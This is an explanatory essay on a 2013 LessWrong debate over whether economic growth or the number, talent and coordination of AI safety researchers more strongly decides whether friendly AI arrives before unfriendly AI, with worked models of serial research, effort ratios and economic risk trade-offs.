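# Whether the talent and coordination of AI safety researchers matter more than the economy for how AI turns out

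## The question and the 2013 exchange that raised it

Research on artificial intelligence divides roughly into two kinds. Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Safety research tries to make them do what people intend and to avoid catastrophe. The two overlap in practice, but people who worry about very powerful AI have often thought the outcome depends on which finishes first. A machine smarter than its makers could do a great deal of good if people already know how to give it acceptable goals, but if they don't, the result could be very bad and impossible to undo. Anything that speeds up one kind of research more than the other therefore matters, even if it has nothing to do with computer science. Possible factors include the state of the economy, which pays for research, and the number of researchers, their ability, their goals, and whether they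 can act together.

Much of the early discussion used the older terms friendly AI (FAI) and unfriendly AI (UFAI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe a benevolent AI. In later usage, a friendly AI is an advanced system whose goals are compatible with human welfare, and an unfriendly AI is any advanced system whose goals are not. An AI can be unfriendly without being hostile and without anyone intending to make it so.

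### Yudkowsky's question

In June 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) asked on the online forum LessWrong, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, whether worlds with 4% or 1% annual growth in real GDP are more likely to get friendly AI before unfriendly AI. (The commenter Vaniver calculated that production doubles in about 18 years at 4% and about 70 years at 1%.) Yudkowsky leaned towards the slower world, chiefly because he thought safety work depends more on long chains of insight, while capability work gains more from extra people and computing power. He disliked this conclusion. He had grown up seeing growth as a large part of human welfare, and he now hesitated to publish the ideas he had been collecting for raising it, such as a national fleet of robotic electric cars. He did not propose trying to slow the world economy, which he wrote seemed likely to have "very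 small marginal effects" and would be risky if attempted in many of the possible ways. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or pass up opportunities to promote growth that happened to arise.

The question assumed that the AI field at large was mostly working towards unfriendly AI (UFAI). The commenter knb argued that to build a friendly system, someone has to understand all of it well enough to know it will keep the values its makers wanted. A system assembled from poorly understood parts might also run, given enough computing power, but it would almost certainly be unfriendly, because friendly designs are such a small fraction of the possible ones. On that view, ordinary AI researchers are working towards UFAI even if they have no bad intentions.

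### Epiphany's reply

A commenter using the name Epiphany doubted that slower growth would help, arguing that the outcome depends on the relative pace of safety and capability work. If safety needs twenty more years at the present pace and capability needs thirty, a slump that halves the pace of both would stretch those to forty and sixty, and safety would still finish first. The economy would matter only if it affected one more than the other. Epiphany wondered whether a recession might slow safety more, since FAI work then depended on nonprofit organisations, which might fare worse than others in a recession.

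"The major point of leverage, I think, is people, not the economy," Epiphany went on, and gave several reasons. The boldest was that people working on friendly AI could win even if those working on unfriendly AI outnumbered them ten to one, provided that the smaller side united and the larger side split into groups that were each smaller than it. Epiphany reasoned that someone who wants to become an AI trillionaire has to start a company and gains nothing by helping rivals, while someone who wants to save the world from AI gains from every competent ally.

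With Epiphany's shares of 10% and 90%, the argument holds only if the 90% split into at least ten groups, each with less than 10% of the researchers. It fails if a single capability group has 15%. The argument also assumes that the two jobs are equally large. If friendly AI takes twice the work, as the commenter Wei Dai supposed for illustration, the united minority must be twice the size of its biggest rival to draw level. The argument further assumes that rivals do not learn from one another, which looks doubtful given other comments in the same discussion. The commenter Benya observed that academics publish more than industry does, and that the largest industrial teams were presumably far smaller than the academic AI community as a whole. Benya guessed that shutting down academic AI research entirely would cut the advantage the capability side gets from having many researchers by a factor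 of a hundred or more. Academics compete for posts and credit but still share results, so selfish motives need not split a field into groups that learn nothing from one another.

Epiphany also expected altruistic organisations to be better run. More honest and less greedy staff would engage in less office politics and be less likely to steal from or betray their colleagues. They might accept smaller salaries, leaving more money for research. People who find meaning in their work might also work harder or have more moments of inspiration than people motivated by pay. A movement worried about a distant danger would tend to attract forward-thinking, realistic people, who may do better at whatever they take up.

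Epiphany also thought the public would eventually shun people who worked on UFAI, as it looks down on anyone who hurts others for profit. Most people in 2013 had never heard of the risk, but it would affect everyone. Public disapproval would put AI workers off such jobs if the public had accurate information about which projects deserved the label. People who know about geniuses had also told Epiphany that geniuses care less about money than others do. If so, a disproportionate number of them might choose FAI over the largest paycheck on offer. Epiphany admitted that solid research on the gifted was lacking and gave no data for the other claims. Studies of researchers' actual motives came from other sources.

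Epiphany concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could act on all of these, but not on the economy. MIRI, earlier named the Singularity Institute, was the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves far surpass human intelligence. In a second comment, Epiphany asked whether someone with that mission should spend any time working out a position on economic growth when they could spend it on FAI.

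"People" here covers both composition and coordination. Composition is the number of AI researchers and their skills, goals and incentives. Coordination is researchers or developers acting on a common plan, which includes agreeing to hold back. Epiphany's calculation about a united tenth depends on coordination, while the hopes about geniuses and public shame concern composition. Composition and coordination can each be good without the other, since a cause could recruit many gifted altruists who then fall out.

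### Viliam_Bur's objections

Viliam_Bur, another commenter, had a similar worry and answered Epiphany nearly line by line. He allowed that selfish people may cooperate less, but said that altruists often demand reverence for the same "applause lights" in return for cooperating. "Applause lights" is the forum's term for sentiments that win approval and commit nobody to anything. Altruists also often pursue status among other altruists instead of money or power, so office politics may persist among them. Selfish people may also be better at getting things done, he argued, because they know that nobody else will look after their interests, whereas altruists spend much of their time discussing what other people, or the government, ought to do.

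Altruists don't share one goal either. They support different causes, compete for donors and public attention, and may even want contradictory things, since some wish to protect nature and others to remove the suffering in it. The public may not disapprove of a rich and celebrated developer, because people dislike those who harm others but also admire high status and despise low status. Viliam_Bur added that geniuses are often crazy, and argued that good intentions and intelligence don't lead directly to success, since communists killed millions of people and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not run the world.

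Viliam_Bur presented this as a list of whatever counterarguments came to mind and disclaimed the opposite thesis, saying only that "it's complicated". The list contains no more data than Epiphany's comment. The jibe about Mensa is the least damaging item, because it shows only that brains and good will are not enough, and Epiphany only had to assume that they help on average. The point about conflicting goals is more damaging, because Epiphany's calculation depends on the minority being united. If it splits into two halves of 5%, neither half can prevail unless the capability groups are smaller than 5%.

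In another comment under Yudkowsky's post, Viliam_Bur related the point more directly to AI, suggesting that nice people might insist on writing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, religious tolerance, or the preservation of nature and cultural heritage into a machine's values. Viliam_Bur also thought that, when it came to building a friendly AI, most people would probably trust someone who professed the approved sentiments more than they trusted Yudkowsky. If that is right, altruists could disagree about what "friendly" means, and the public might never gain the accurate knowledge that Epiphany's hope of deterrence depends on.

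Epiphany claimed that a small organisation can do something about people but almost nothing about the economy. Nobody answered this claim, though it has held up best of the claims Epiphany made. Its implications depend on how one defines "economy" and "leverage".

### The economy and the money that goes into AI

The macroeconomy is the set of economy-wide conditions, such as growth, recessions and interest rates. AI capital spending is what companies invest in data centres, chips and power for AI. The two can move in opposite directions. In one of the highest-scored comments in the discussion, Kawoomba replied to Yudkowsky that research and development, especially foundational work, is such a small part of world GDP that almost any other effect can dominate it. For instance, a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but greatly speed up research on technologies with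 military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that the share is small.

In his other comments, he separated the two more sharply than in his post. He would have welcomed a cut in science funding that left growth intact, other things equal. He wrote that moving resources away from AI specifically would slow UFAI without reducing general prosperity, though he noted that some of the relevant research went on in trading firms and a lot more at Google. He also held that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, is "not like vanilla econ growth". He thought a world in which chips improved only about as fast as the economy, by 4 or 5% a year, would have a much higher chance of survival. So a person can think that GDP growth hardly affects how AI turns out and that money for chips is decisive. Epiphany's contrast between people and "the economy" is most plausible if "the economy" means the macroeconomy.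 It doesn't settle whether people matter more than AI capital spending, which among other things determines what the researchers have to work with.

### Influence, leverage and sign

The systems analyst Donella Meadows, in *Leverage Points*, described such points as places in a complex system where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything. That definition leaves out who does the shifting and what it costs them, and arguments about people and the economy often go astray over exactly this. Influence, as used here, is how much the outcome would change if a factor changed. Leverage is how much a given actor can change the outcome through that factor, per unit of effort. Write $P$ for the probability of a good outcome, $x$ for the factor and $e$ for the actor's effort:

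$$\frac{dP}{de} = \frac{dP}{dx} \times \frac{dx}{de}$$

The left side is leverage and the first term on the right is influence. The last term is the actor's grip on the factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one percentage point less growth a year would raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points, while doubling the number of safety researchers would raise it by 1. On those changes, growth has the greater influence. Now consider a small institute. A year of its work might shift world growth by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, worth 0.00005 points of probability. The same year spent on recruitment might enlarge the safety field by a tenth, worth about 0.1. For the institute, people are two thousand times the stronger lever. A large central bank, which can visibly move growth and has no idea how to recruit a safety researcher, would face the reverse. (Even the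 comparison of influence depends on a choice of units, since nothing makes a point of growth and a doubling of the field changes of equal size.)

So people can be the stronger lever among MIRI's options without being what decides the future. The 2013 discussion supports the first claim well. Rob Bensinger argued that the FAI field was so small that a slight absolute gain in money or intellectual power should matter more than a large change in the speed of the rest of AI. Yudkowsky made a similar point about start-ups whose founders give a noticeable fraction of the wealth to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The sums are trivial compared with world growth but would be a far larger fraction of FAI funding. He also thought the movement was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb replied that this comparison depends on how much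 the movement's growth relies on the economy's, and guessed that it does to some extent, though less than one for one. If so, the two factors are not fully separate, and a recession might leave the safety field with fewer recruits.

Having leverage over a factor helps only if one pushes it in the right direction. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed settling a factor's sign, meaning whether one wants more or less of it, before considering leverage. He tentatively favored faster progress on controlling AI, more international cooperation, a growing effective altruism movement and slower progress in computer hardware. He found the sign of economic growth "very difficult to tell". *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* also lists economic growth under "Areas where the sign is unclear". To show that the difficulty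 extends even to small improvements, Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be to make AI arrive slightly sooner, in which case the mailing list could leave the world worse off in expectation.

Growth was also a cautionary example outside the debate about AI. In a text that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, Meadows describes it as a real leverage point that world leaders push "with all their might in the wrong direction". Her concern was poverty and environmental destruction.

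Even a powerful factor has a smaller expected effect if it might either help or hurt. In the invented example, if slower growth is as likely to lower the chance of a good outcome by 5 points as to raise it by 5, its expected gain is zero. If doubling the safety field has an 80% chance of adding 1 point and a 20% chance of subtracting 1, its expected gain is 0.6 points, so the weaker influence is the better bet even before considering how hard it is to change. Doubling the field could do harm because safety researchers make discoveries that capability researchers can use, and some of the talented people whom the cause attracts may end up building the systems that worried them. Bensinger thought that an innovation that sped up FAI twice as much as AI in general would, on paper, probably still be a bad idea unless FAI required it.

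## Arguments from how research work adds up over time

Epiphany pointed out that if economic growth sped up all research equally, it would not change whether safety or capability research finished first. Yudkowsky's case for slower growth therefore depends on a difference between the two kinds of research. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, while parallel work can be done by many people at once. A hundred extra people would greatly speed up labelling a million photographs, which is almost entirely parallel, but would do little to speed up finding a long proof, which is mostly serial.

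### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky assumed that the outcome depends on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. If humanity lost, he thought the most likely reason would be that safety researchers ran out of time to work through the long chain of results behind a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how a machine could keep rewriting itself without losing its original goals. He worried somewhat less about getting the right goals into the machine to begin with (the "goal transfer problem"). He thought safety work was more mathematical than capability work and depended more on insight. People who build an AI without such a theory can cobble together many pieces, so they can divide the labour more easily, and they probably gain more from raw computing power.

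Growth supplies researchers and computers to both sides, but on these premises the capability side gets more out of them. A simple formula shows how this could change the winner. If a project needs $D$ years of serial work and $W$ researcher-years of parallel work, then $n$ researchers finish it in

$$T = D + \frac{W}{n}$$

years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety needs 30 years of serial work and 1,000 researcher-years of parallel work, while capability needs 10 years and 3,000 researcher-years. With 100 researchers on each side, both take 40 years. If growth doubles both workforces, safety takes 35 years and capability 25, so unfriendly AI arrives first. If stagnation halves them, safety takes 50 years and capability 70.

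Yudkowsky expected people to reply that economic growth also brings more donors, more geniuses and earlier technology for raising human intelligence. He wrote that all of these help capability research too, and that counting only their benefits to safety can produce a spurious argument for growth. But when the commenter James Miller imagined a generation of genetically engineered geniuses, Yudkowsky guessed that having smarter researchers would favour safety over capability even more than the difference in serial depth does, the effect on which his own argument about growth relied.

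Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky was wrong about which of two safety problems was harder. Goal transfer seemed to him harder and more philosophical, and he thought humanity had plenty of technical talent to recruit later but much less untapped philosophical talent. If he is right, safety research is short of philosophical talent as well as time.

In 2013, the evidence that safety work is more serial was mostly Yudkowsky's impression of his own field. The commenter Vaniver suggested that people may overestimate how serial their own work is and how easily others could divide theirs. As a test, Vaniver proposed asking people whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months or one working for a year, and whether their answer would change for somebody in another field. Another commenter, jimrandomh, found it easier to believe that progress in computer chips was serial,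 because the semiconductor industry already had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from parallel work, which was not true of FAI research. Yudkowsky answered that unfriendly AI depends mostly on the cumulative volume of parallel research, so economic growth would matter even if chips improved at a fixed pace.

The formula supports jimrandomh on one point. With only 10 researchers, the safety project takes 130 years, including 100 years of work that could be split among more people. Adding 10 researchers would save 50 years. Work that has to be done in sequence becomes the main obstacle only when a field is large, and the Friendly AI field in 2013 was tiny.

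### Christiano's five claims

Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, doubted that any of this could be the main effect of economic growth. He listed five claims that the argument needed and wrote that he didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of them more than a 1/2 chance. If the claims were independent and each had exactly a 1/2 chance, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. Christiano put it below 1%. He guessed that even if all five were true, an extra 1% of economic productivity for one year would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by the 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, and he thought almost any other consequence of growth would have a larger effect. He expected the benefit from a lower cumulative risk of war to be several orders of magnitude larger.

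Yudkowsky replied that this method can make anything look improbable. Someone could list many supposed requirements for a moon landing, include some that turned out to be unnecessary, leave out alternative routes, and conclude that nobody would ever reach the moon. He called this the "unpacking fallacy" and gave his own odds.

| Claim in Christiano's list | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the world gets FAI or UFAI matters most for future welfare | At most 1/2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour (83–91%) |
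| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 1/2 | Not relevant to the argument |
| A theory of goal stability mainly decides which one the world gets, and the theory's main difficulty is its serial depth | At most 1/2 for each half | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, taken together (67–80%) |
| A 1% boost to the economy in one year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | At most 1/2 | 10:1 or better (91% or more), given the first claim |

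Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives a probability of roughly one half to two thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's figure. The psychological literature did not settle which way of asking is better. Chris Hallquist looked through it and reported that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". That finding is about lists of alternatives, whereas Christiano had listed requirements that must all be met. Nick Beckstead added that such results show that people are inconsistent, but not which of their answers is better.

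Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they were estimating different things. Christiano was asking how large the effect is, while Yudkowsky wanted to know only its direction, and thought the case for safety work being more parallel than capabilities work was weaker than the case against. Christiano accepted that even a tiny effect could decide the matter if no other factors were involved, but he thought others were. He also denied that more people would do harm even if safety were a theoretical problem. He wrote that it would be ridiculous to say that putting more people to work on a dam makes them less likely to understand it by the time they build it, on the grounds that one of them might stumble on an ad hoc design.

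Christiano's positive case started from the same observation as Epiphany's, that speeding up everything is neutral, so the effect of growth depends on what it doesn't speed up equally. Growth accelerates most of what people are trying to do, including education, science, philosophy and better government. It doesn't accelerate ageing or natural disasters, and it accelerates wars, accidents and resource depletion less than proportionally. So a faster-growing world goes through fewer wars before it reaches any given level of technology. People also get more education in a lifetime, because they learn more efficiently and age no faster. Christiano concluded that the effect should be positive as long as most people are trying to do good things.

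Yudkowsky asked which of these things would save the world faster than computer science destroyed it. He noted that terrorists would not outspend MIT or Google on AI research. He also suspected that the disagreement came from different views about a "local FOOM", in which a single AI project improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Christiano gave a very fast FOOM a small probability, but said he would favour better education and public discussion even in that case. For example, he said, someone deciding whether to run an AI might correctly choose to delay. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would have led to that choice, since the person would face it at the same level of science but with fewer years of serial thought behind it.

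To isolate the effect, he proposed imagining a world that had reached its 2013 level of development ten years early, in 2003, and asking whether it would be better or worse prepared for AI. Christiano's answer needs no special theory of AI, because it relies on there being ten fewer years in which a war could start. But it does not show that people would be better prepared for the problem Yudkowsky feared, because a safety researcher in that world might be just as well educated but have had less time to think.

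### Whether growth gives researchers more time

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, sympathised with other people's criticisms of Yudkowsky's argument but granted his other assumptions to point out what she saw as a more basic problem. She argued that he had the effect of growth on parallel work backwards. If the population doesn't increase much, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done, and fewer newcomers have to learn the subject from scratch. That makes research less parallel, which should help whichever project is harder to split among people working at the same time. Even a robotic car or a more efficient coffee lid gives a researcher more time for research. On this view, growth is like slowing time down, because people can do more each year.

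In the formula, Yudkowsky's growth raises $n$, the number of researchers, while Grace's keeps $n$ fixed and makes each researcher faster. If the 100 researchers on each side do both serial and parallel tasks twice as fast, safety and capability each take 20 years instead of 40, so they still tie. Safety also benefits because research passes from one person to another less often. A chain of reasoning that would have taken two successive 30-year careers now fits into one.

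Christiano agreed with Grace. He wrote that growth would hardly change the number of people working at any one time, so it is neutral by that measure and favourable if one counts everyone who takes part over the life of the project. Yudkowsky had put odds of 10:1 or better on growth affecting AI work partly because a wealthier planet would, other things equal, have more AI researchers. Christiano thought growth would draw only a few people into AI from other tasks, though he noted that AI received a larger share of additional spending than of existing spending, which would support Yudkowsky's case.

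Grace's point holds for time lost to traffic and errands, but researchers can regain only so many hours that way. Doubling national income would not let a researcher who already thinks for eight hours a day think for sixteen. Computers and better tools also speed up some tasks far more than others, and Yudkowsky had argued that capability work benefits more from computing power than safety work does. Grace recognised that her conclusion would fail if growth sped up many activities but not thought and preparation, though she did not think it was obvious that growth works this way. The disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on how much extra wealth goes into hiring more AI researchers and how much into making existing ones more productive.

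### Wei Dai's example

Wei Dai offered a different reason for preferring slow growth, one that does not need serial depth at all. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 units a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 units and receives 1 unit a year. In an economy that never grows, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by a fraction $g$ a year, capability researchers have completed $10(e^{gT}-1)/g$ units by year $T$. Setting this equal to 1,000 gives the deadline:

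$$T = \frac{\ln(1+100g)}{g}$$

At 5% growth that is $\ln 6/0.05$, or about 36 years. (Wei Dai put it at about 35.) Dai argued that something might have happened in the lost 64 years to change the odds. He thought growth might raise the chance of such an event in any one year, but not by enough to make up for the shorter wait. If the annual chance is constant in each case, the event would have to be about 2.8 times as likely each year in the growing economy for the total chance to be the same.

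Safety researchers complete only 100 of their 2,000 units, or 5%, by the deadline in either economy. They do 1 unit a year for 100 years in the flat economy, and an increasing amount each year for 36 years in the growing one. This supports the commenter mwengler's objection to Yudkowsky that a slower economy merely delays the result if it doesn't change the proportions of work.

This holds at any growth rate. If safety always receives $r$ units of effort for every unit that capability receives, it has received $1{,}000r$ units when capability reaches 1,000. Safety needs 2,000, so $r$ must be 2. In the example, $r$ is 0.1, which makes safety about 9% of all effort, close to the 10% in Epiphany's calculation. Its share would have to be two thirds. With total effort unchanged, that would mean moving about 63% of capability work to safety. In this model, the split between safety and capability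 work decides the outcome, and economic growth determines how much time people have to change that split.

Recruitment could instead shift the balance between safety and capability effort gradually. If capability effort stays flat, safety effort has to grow by about 4.5% a year to finish by the deadline. If capability effort grows by 5% a year, safety effort has to grow by about 16%. Safety effort must overtake capability effort well before the deadline in both cases, after about 51 years in the flat economy and 21 in the growing one. Growth means the proportions have to change much sooner, though not by more.

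A year of coordinated restraint by AI developers achieves more in a growing economy than in a flat one, because the richer world does far more safety work each year. If developers stopped all capability work just before they finished and waited for safety to catch up, with safety effort continuing on its earlier path, they would wait about 1,900 years in the flat economy and 56 in the growing one. Neither pause seems likely, but someone who expects developers to cooperate has less reason to fear growth than someone who doesn't.

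### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Wei Dai's example assumes that both efforts grow in proportion to the economy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician commenting as owencb, doubted this. He argued that safety research is a luxury in the short term and that more prosperous societies probably devote a larger share of people and money to luxuries, whereas capability work can attract funds by promising profits. If a 5% growth rate raises capability effort by 5% a year and safety effort by 10%, safety researchers will have completed 350 units by the 36-year deadline, three and a half times as many as in the flat economy. Faster growth helps in this case, but they will still have done only 17.5% of the work needed.

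Cotton-Barratt was less sure that this general tendency applied in 2013, because most safety research then came out of the effective altruism movement, which was growing quickly for reasons other than economic growth. Yudkowsky had replied to Wei Dai that many of the likely ways for "something to happen" centred on that movement. If the movement keeps outgrowing the economy, every extra year before the deadline improves the ratio. Cotton-Barratt called this the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad. He guessed that the elasticity of the movement's growth rate with respect to the economy's (the percentage by which the first changes when the second changes by 1%) was between zero and one. He was more confident that it was above zero than that it was below one.

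In Wei Dai's model, if the economy and capability effort grow by 2% a year, the deadline is 55 years away, and safety effort must grow by about 9.6% a year to finish by then. At 4%, the deadline is 40 years away and safety effort must grow by 14.0% a year. Doubling economic growth therefore leaves safety no worse off if it also raises the movement's growth rate by about 46%, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.55. Cotton-Barratt's range includes values above and below that, and nobody in the discussion had measured the elasticity. So even if the movement was outgrowing the economy, that would not settle whether slower economic growth was good for safety.

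The amounts of work need not stay fixed either. If cheaper computing halves the work that capability researchers have left, from 1,000 units to 500, safety researchers complete only 50 units before the deadline instead of 100, and the ratio they need rises from two to one to four to one. Spending on chips can change the outcome in this way even though economy-wide growth cannot. Any discovery that halves the safety problem has the opposite effect, which is one reason to expect a few exceptional researchers to matter more than their numbers suggest. (AI systems that now carry out some safety research could also change how much is left for people to do.)

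A more serious omission is serial work. Wei Dai's units are interchangeable, so a thousand recruits can do in a year what one person does in a thousand years. If safety research instead takes at least 50 years however many people join it, the flat economy leaves enough time and composition still decides the outcome. With 5% growth, the deadline comes after 36 years and no amount of recruitment can help. Growth can therefore decide the outcome by itself when the minimum serial time lies between the two deadlines, which is the most defensible form of Yudkowsky's argument. Cotton-Barratt replied that institutions can reduce that minimum. Peer review, for instance, lets mathematicians build on results they have not checked themselves, and he thought such arrangements had allowed people to explore new areas of mathematics quickly. He estimated that extra people would be only slightly less useful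 to FAI than they first appear. He also expected many more people to join the field before AI arrived, and suspected that Yudkowsky was picturing the existing researchers doing much of the work.

The example also assumes that people can do safety research separately from capability research. But half of the safety work may have to wait until capability research is 80% finished and there are advanced systems to study. The remaining 1,000 units would then have to fit into the last 20 years of the flat economy, or into fewer than 4 years of the growing one. The ratio needed in that period is five to one in both cases. Holding back at the end would then be especially valuable, because it would add time when safety researchers could make the most use of it. If safety discoveries also help capability researchers, some safety work reduces the time left for the rest. Wei Dai gave this as a reason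 to work on goal transfer before stable self-improvement, since he thought results on goal transfer would be less useful to anyone building unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently competent government might run a safety project with thousands of researchers and enforce secrecy as governments do in cryptography. This might not remove the steps that must be done in sequence, but it would let more people work in parallel without giving their results to people building unfriendly AI. He usually considered such a project politically impossible.

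Wei Dai's example also adds all capability researchers' work into one total, whereas Epiphany pictured a divided field. If their 10 units a year came from twenty equal groups that shared nothing, a united safety field producing one unit a year would tie with each group. But the more the groups learn from one another, the closer each group's effective rate comes to 10.

### Differential technological development

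The finding that proportions matter more than overall speed resembles Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he recommended slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that protect against such threats. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so growth that speeds up everything equally neither follows nor violates it. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* applies similar reasoning to ideas and institutions. Besides the kind of AI research that MIRI did, it recommends advancing philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and social institutions for cooperation, so that society is more likely to work out how to use powerful tools before it has them.

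Bostrom also distinguished state risks from step risks, which explains much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. A state risk lasts as long as the world remains in a certain condition, so total exposure increases with time. The danger of nuclear war, for example, lasts while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as first creating machines much smarter than people. Going faster reduces exposure to a state risk but does not generally reduce a step risk, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger. Christiano was mostly thinking about state risks and Yudkowsky about a step risk.

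Wei Dai's two deadlines can be used to weigh the risk of war against the time available to prepare for AI. If a ruinous war has a 0.5% chance of starting in any year, the world has a 39% chance of suffering one within 100 years, the deadline under slower growth, and a 16% chance within 36 years, the deadline under faster growth. If such a war rules out a good outcome, faster growth does net harm only when the shorter preparation cuts the chance of getting AI right by more than about 27%, for example from 60% to below 44%. The calculation gives both worlds the same annual risk of war, so it holds even if Yudkowsky was right to doubt that moderately slower growth leads to world wars. It does assume that war would be about as bad for the long-term future as a failure with AI. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thought that even a war that killed nearly everyone might not be that bad for the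 long-term future.

Growth might also affect coordination directly by changing how people treat one another. In a comment written years after the original discussion, Eli Tyre wanted people to develop advanced AI when trust is high and scarcity is low, and feared that slow enough growth would make society more bitter and cutthroat. Rob Bensinger thought that AI research after a great catastrophe might be more military, centralised and short-sighted, though he acknowledged that the catastrophe could also make the survivors more careful. On either view, safety would depend on people's willingness to cooperate, which would depend partly on the economy.

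Yudkowsky distrusted any argument that faster progress would change people's beliefs and so lead them to support the right policy. He noted that many rich countries on friendly terms with one another were not supporting the policies he wanted. Another commenter suggested that a slump would make people more willing to take technological risks and less willing to listen to cautious dissenters. Yudkowsky answered that one could just as easily expect slow growth to make people listen to pessimists about technology, and fast growth to encourage them to go full speed ahead on everything.

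## Economic models of growth and catastrophic risk

In Wei Dai's example, the share of effort going into safety was fixed in advance. Economists who model catastrophic risk usually let a society choose how much to spend on safety, then ask how growth changes that choice. They measure danger with a hazard rate, roughly the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

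*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether speeding up technology in general makes it more or less likely that humanity ever goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Yudkowsky asked nearly the same question.

The analysis begins with a world that has no safety policy, where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The probability of long-term survival is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the sum of the yearly risks. If $X$ is finite, faster growth lowers it because the world spends less time at each level of technology. If $X$ is infinite, a temporary burst of growth leaves it infinite, but permanently faster growth can sometimes make it finite, making long-term survival possible. Long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, so a world that stopped developing at a constant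 risk of 0.1% a year would have a 50% chance of lasting 693 years but no chance of lasting forever.

Nothing in this simple version explains why the risk should ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can buy safety. $A_t$ is the level of technology in year $t$ and also the most that people could consume that year. They actually consume a share $x_t$ of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky products. The yearly risk is

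$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the scale. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, doubling technology doubles the risk and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. The model requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$, which means that a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety.

How much the planner spends on safety depends on $\gamma$, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma = 1$ (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At $\gamma = 1.5$, each doubling adds only about 71% as much as the one before. A rich society with a high $\gamma$ therefore loses little well-being by giving up a tenth of its consumption, and it has a good future to protect.

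In a poor society, the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises along with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts cutting $x$, and the risk eventually falls at a yearly rate that approaches

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate. The result turns on $\gamma$ being greater than 1. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the risk still falls, but too slowly for the total to stay finite, and if $\gamma$ is below 1 it settles at a constant level. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

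In the numerical example, technology grows by 2% a year, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. The present is year 75, counting from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around year 100, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly risk would rise at once to about 0.12%, but the world would skip ten risky years and everything after them would happen ten years sooner. Overall, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

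So faster growth can raise risk for a while and still lower the total risk. The reduction is small, though, and the result is about speeding up every technology that matters for risk, so it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI alone.

### Jones's trade between growth and survival

In the model above, the planner takes the pace of technology as given and decides how much safety to buy. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead asked when people should continue with AI and when they should stop. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Notes on a lecture Jones gave about the work (Markus' Academy, 2023) describe a social planner who decides whether to use AI, starting with the case of log utility.

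The simplest form of the trade needs little mathematics. Suppose AI raises consumption by $g = 10\%$ a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, $\delta$, for as long as people keep using it to grow. The planner should stop when

$$\delta\,u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c)$$

The left side is the loss from another year of danger, since extinction would destroy all the well-being $u(c)$ that people enjoy. The right side is the gain from another year of growth. The answers below assume that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

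| Curvature $\gamma$ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

With log utility ($\gamma = 1$), the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone in exchange for enormous wealth, but with $\gamma = 2$ the planner stops using AI within five years. Economists could easily disagree about whether $\gamma$ is 1 or 2, so the model can't be used to decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable until people settle how much extra wealth is worth to them. The calculation also leaves out any lives that AI saves, for instance by curing diseases, which would justify taking more risk.

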